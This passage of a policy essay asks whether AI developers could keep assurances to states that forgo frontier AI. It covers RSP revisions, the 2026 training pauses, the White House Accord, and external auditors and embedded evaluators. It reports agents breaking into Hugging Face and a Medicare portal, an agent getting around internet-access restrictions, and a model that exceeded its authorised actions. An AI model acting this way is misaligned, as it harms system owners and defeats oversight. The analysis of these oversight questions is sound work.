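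**Successor systems.** AI already helps build new AI, so a system that refuses to attack might help create one that doesn't refuse. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on its successor unless the successor had the same guarantee. This would be even harder than steering a single system. It would also be dangerous, because developers would deliberately give up some of their ability to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong. The same technique could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones. It also would not stop human engineers from building a new system without the old one's help.

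Patell and Guest do not claim that anyone can now build an AI that can't be used against a forgoing state. Such a state should treat a promise of one much as it would treat a promise of a perfect missile shield. Writing sovereignty into a model specification is far more achievable, but it only makes a breach slower and easier to notice.

### The veto objection

Any technique that lets a company block its own government raises the question of who gave the company that right. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump wrote that such decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. It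 adds that a supplier's power to withhold critical technology can endanger an operation even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage it.

The usual reply is that a company's refusal to sell a product is not a veto, because the government can still buy it elsewhere, build it or pass a law. Lin noted that the Pentagon was undisputedly free to choose its AI vendor, Amodei had offered to help it change suppliers, and Hegseth himself had said there were plenty of others. The reply is convincing on these facts, because Anthropic set limits only on how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's own product.

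According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction, which would have been closer to a real veto. A commander who had to call a supplier in the middle of an operation would have good reason to complain. The reply also fails if there is no other supplier, as with Starlink, or if a company withdraws a service that soldiers' lives already depend on.

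A developer's refusal is easiest to justify when the government has other suppliers, but then it hardly protects anybody. It protects a forgoing state best when the government has no other supplier, but in that case a few executives are overruling elected leaders on a question of war. They might also use that power in ways the forgoing state did not want, since a company able to block an attack on a country could also block help that the home government had promised that country.

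Government approval in advance, preferably in a statute, would avoid most of this, because a developer that refused to take part in a breach would then be obeying the law rather than acting on its own preferences. Michael complained in his March memorandum that Anthropic wanted to constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law required, and he could not have said that about a limit Congress had enacted.

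Voters might later elect a government that wanted to remove the limit. Ordinary treaties allow for this. For example, a member of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A perfect foreclosure guarantee would prevent any later government from removing the limit, which is a democratic objection to the guarantee even if engineers could make it work. An assurance could instead let the home government lift the limit after a fixed notice period to the forgoing state, perhaps a year or more, since rebuilding an AI programme would take far longer than three months.

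## Would a developer keep a promise of its own?

No AI developer seems to have given a foreign state an assurance in return for that state giving up frontier AI. The closest evidence comes from safety promises developers have made to their own government and the public. Developers have a mixed record of keeping these promises, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company has done so.

### The 2023 commitments

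In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

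Two researchers separately scored every company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They used only what the companies had published. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3% and Apple bottom with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports.)

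The study measured public disclosure, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and too much detail could help a thief. Some of them hardly develop models. High scores can also mislead. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, in many cases because they had no models that produce either.

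More than a year after most of the companies signed, careful researchers still couldn't establish what many of them had done, which is worrying for a forgoing state. The White House had set up no way to check. A negative assurance would be even harder to assess from public documents, because a company can describe its security programme but can't publish proof that it has never helped to attack anybody.

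The six leading developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to let an American government institute test their models. A forgoing state would have to negotiate that kind of access for itself.

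### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

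Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in much narrower circumstances, which all involve "highly capable" models, those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic clearly leads in building such a model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

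Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the safeguards it might need were beyond any single company. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

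Many people had taken the pledge to be unconditional. Some of them commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. One recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that his own writing had discussed escape clauses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*.

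Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent ones. They fault the company for not correcting the impression that the pledge was binding, but on balance they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that nobody will keep. They report that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. An assurance that let the developer decide whether a breach had occurred would have the same flaw.

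Pete Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic is itself unlikely to have caused the change, although both came on the same day and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the change to the Pentagon's pressure. One of the safety goals that accompanied the new policy was dated 19 February, five days before the ultimatum, and Anthropic went on to refuse what Hegseth wanted.

A state that had closed its AI programme because of a pledge like this might have had no warning of the change. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic need not publish a new version until the day it takes effect, and it made four more revisions by early July. Other developers can also change their policies. METR's *Common Elements of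 Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety policies of 12 companies. Eight of the policies, including Anthropic's old one, set conditions for halting development, and all 12 provided for updates.

But the case is a better guide to positive assurances than to negative ones. A negative assurance should be easier to keep than a pledge to pause, because a developer that declines to attack a foreign country loses only that work, while one that stops training falls behind its competitors. A positive assurance is more like the pledge, because a developer that reserves scarce computing power for a forgoing state has less for its own research.

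### The pauses of 2026

Within months of Anthropic's change, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back work at some disadvantage to themselves. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in another run got around restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools.

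A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay, which moved the first stage of training the company's next model from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced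 AI models to improve safety*.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and to set up restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal.

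It is hard to say how much this cost Anthropic. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, put the rise at 8%. Investors may have thought that caution would protect the business, or may have feared something worse. Either way, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices than it would be if the shares had fallen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company's wider record is uneven, in that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

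These pauses show that a developer can stop expensive work when it wants to. They are weaker evidence of whether it would keep a promise, because Anthropic had not promised this delay. But OpenAI may have paused partly to follow its own framework, which requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches the highest level of danger.

The companies also had their own reasons to stop, since a model that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI probably protected foreigners as well as Americans, because a model that exceeds its authority could get into a hospital's network in any country. But a forgoing state needs to know what a developer would do if only foreigners were at risk and the work was profitable. That state would have no vote in the developer's home country, no shares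 in the company and no regulator with power over it. None of the pauses tested a developer under those conditions.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one-page accord as voluntary. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, each company is to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems.

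Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no enforceable federal requirements. A company could ignore it without breaking the law, though it might get into trouble if it told investors it was complying. The lack of legal force was deliberate. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

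On 3 December officials met the signatories to set some dates, and CNA (2026) published the White House's account.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways" |
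| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

This is an improvement on 2023, when the companies agreed to no dates and no auditor. Outsiders should be able to find out fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor. A company that missed such an easy target would be a poor candidate for a harder promise, but meeting it would prove much less, because the companies choose and pay their own auditors and nothing in the White House's account requires them to publish the findings.

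The controls due in January come closest to what a forgoing state would want, because they could prevent accidents like the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. They would not prevent an attack ordered by the developer or its government, since the model would be behaving as they expected. The companies also made these promises to the US government, which could release them at any time. A forgoing state could ask the home government to extend the accord so that each auditor had to tell the forgoing state about any incident that affected its networks.

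### What could undo a sincere promise

Developers admit to competition more readily than to any other pressure. Even a negative assurance can become harder to keep if a rival takes the work that a developer refuses, as OpenAI did within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. The developer may then conclude that its refusal protects nobody, because the attack will happen anyway. When Anthropic changed its policy, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, warned of a similar danger. In comments to Time that Engadget repeated, he described a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm limits goes wrong through a series of small steps.

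A developer's leaders may also change. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, six weeks after the company signed the accord, amid a scandal involving a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied it directly. Nvidia mainly makes chips, but the president could presumably lobby a developer's board in the same way. If he wanted a developer to break its promise to a foreign state, he could press for a chief executive who would do so willingly, and might not need to give an order.

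A contract still binds a company after its leaders change, because the company is the same legal person, but a pledge lasts only as long as the new leaders support it. A change of ownership is more dangerous, because a developer could sell its weights and hire out its engineers to another company, and the forgoing state might be left with a contract that binds only a shell company. The contract should require any buyer to take on the same duties and let the state go to arbitration before the sale is complete.

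Anthropic gained many new owners when it listed its shares in November. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. That gives them some protection if they keep an expensive promise, but the law largely lets them decide what the purpose requires, and it does not give a foreign government the right to sue them.

An order from the home government is the hardest pressure to resist. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 directive within hours, and Huawei never persuaded Britain that it could refuse Beijing. As a partial safeguard against secret orders, a developer could regularly tell the forgoing state that it had received none. If the statements stopped, the state would know that something was wrong. Some internet companies have published such statements, known as warrant canaries, but it is unclear whether an American court would let a company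 use one to get around a ban on disclosure.

### Outside audits and embedded evaluators

Outside auditors could help with the weakness Wang and colleagues found, that companies report on themselves. Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers are a useful model. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They have 30 days to comment publicly on Anthropic's risk reports, and can criticise the company's conduct.

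But Williams and Freund point out that the policy originally required such a review only under narrow conditions. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one. Anthropic still mostly assesses its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built a better system for finding ways around its models' safeguards almost three months ahead of its target date. That is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the goal, set the deadline and judged the result.

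A forgoing state would instead need an auditor to check whether anyone had used the developer's systems against it. The auditor would have to see records of internal use and of what customers did, which no developer is likely to show a foreign government. An independent firm chosen by both sides might be acceptable. Anthropic already plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work, which such a firm could examine.

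Embedded evaluators go further, because they work inside the company and can notice things that nobody thought to put in a report. In September Anthropic pledged to admit evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the work but says it falls well short of Altman's pledge.

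Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for only four months, and another group, Transluce, has only six weeks. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can talk to. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was backing away from Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the accord.

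None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the work most like checking an assurance. The episode is also direct evidence on whether developers keep their promises, because the contracts that followed Altman's broad public pledge two months later gave the evaluators much less than he had offered. A state should therefore negotiate the terms of access before it gives anything up.

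### Money at stake and matching promises

Auditors and evaluators can discover a breach, but somebody has to make the developer pay for it. The deterrent that a contract adds is *qD*, the chance of proof multiplied by the damages. Suppose a developer deposits $10 billion in a third country, to be paid out if arbitrators find a breach. With a 10% chance of proof, the deposit deters breaches worth less than $1 billion to the developer. If good auditors raise the chance to 40%, it deters breaches worth less than $4 billion. Arbitration and auditing therefore work much better together than separately.

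The deposit would be large but not absurd, at less than 1% of Anthropic's value, which was around $1.3 trillion at the end of November. It would still not hold the developer to its promise if a government offered it far more or threatened to ruin it. A forgoing state short of money might also be tempted to invent breaches, so the arbitrators should be able to make it pay for doing so.

If competition is what breaks promises, rivals could promise the same thing. Anthropic's policy already works partly like this, since some of its commitments apply only if competitors take similar precautions. But promises that depend on each other can also fail together. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of abandoning their promise in any year, independently of the others. The chance that one particular developer keeps an unconditional promise for five years is about 77%. If its promise lapses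 as soon as any of the four gives up, the chance falls to about 36%:

0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.77

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36

Matching might make each developer less likely to give up, because it would lose less business to the others. But matching would have to cut the yearly chance of giving up from 5% to about 1.3% to get back to 77%. It would be safer for the promise not to attack to be unconditional, and for only the expensive duties to depend on what rivals do. Those duties might include slowing down research or reserving computing power.

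Even if American companies all made the same promise, it would not bind Chinese companies, which Amodei estimates are six to 12 months behind. That lead leaves some room for delays of a few weeks, but much less for a promise that holds American developers back for years.

Legislation would be the surest way to make American rivals match a developer's promise. In his November essay, Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, with regulators able to block unsafe models. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and Lau and colleagues report that voters want action on AI but that what form it would take is unclear. Amodei's proposals concern the safety of AI systems in general, so a forgoing state would need Congress to also ban developers from helping to attack any country that holds an American assurance,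 and to have the evaluators check that developers comply.
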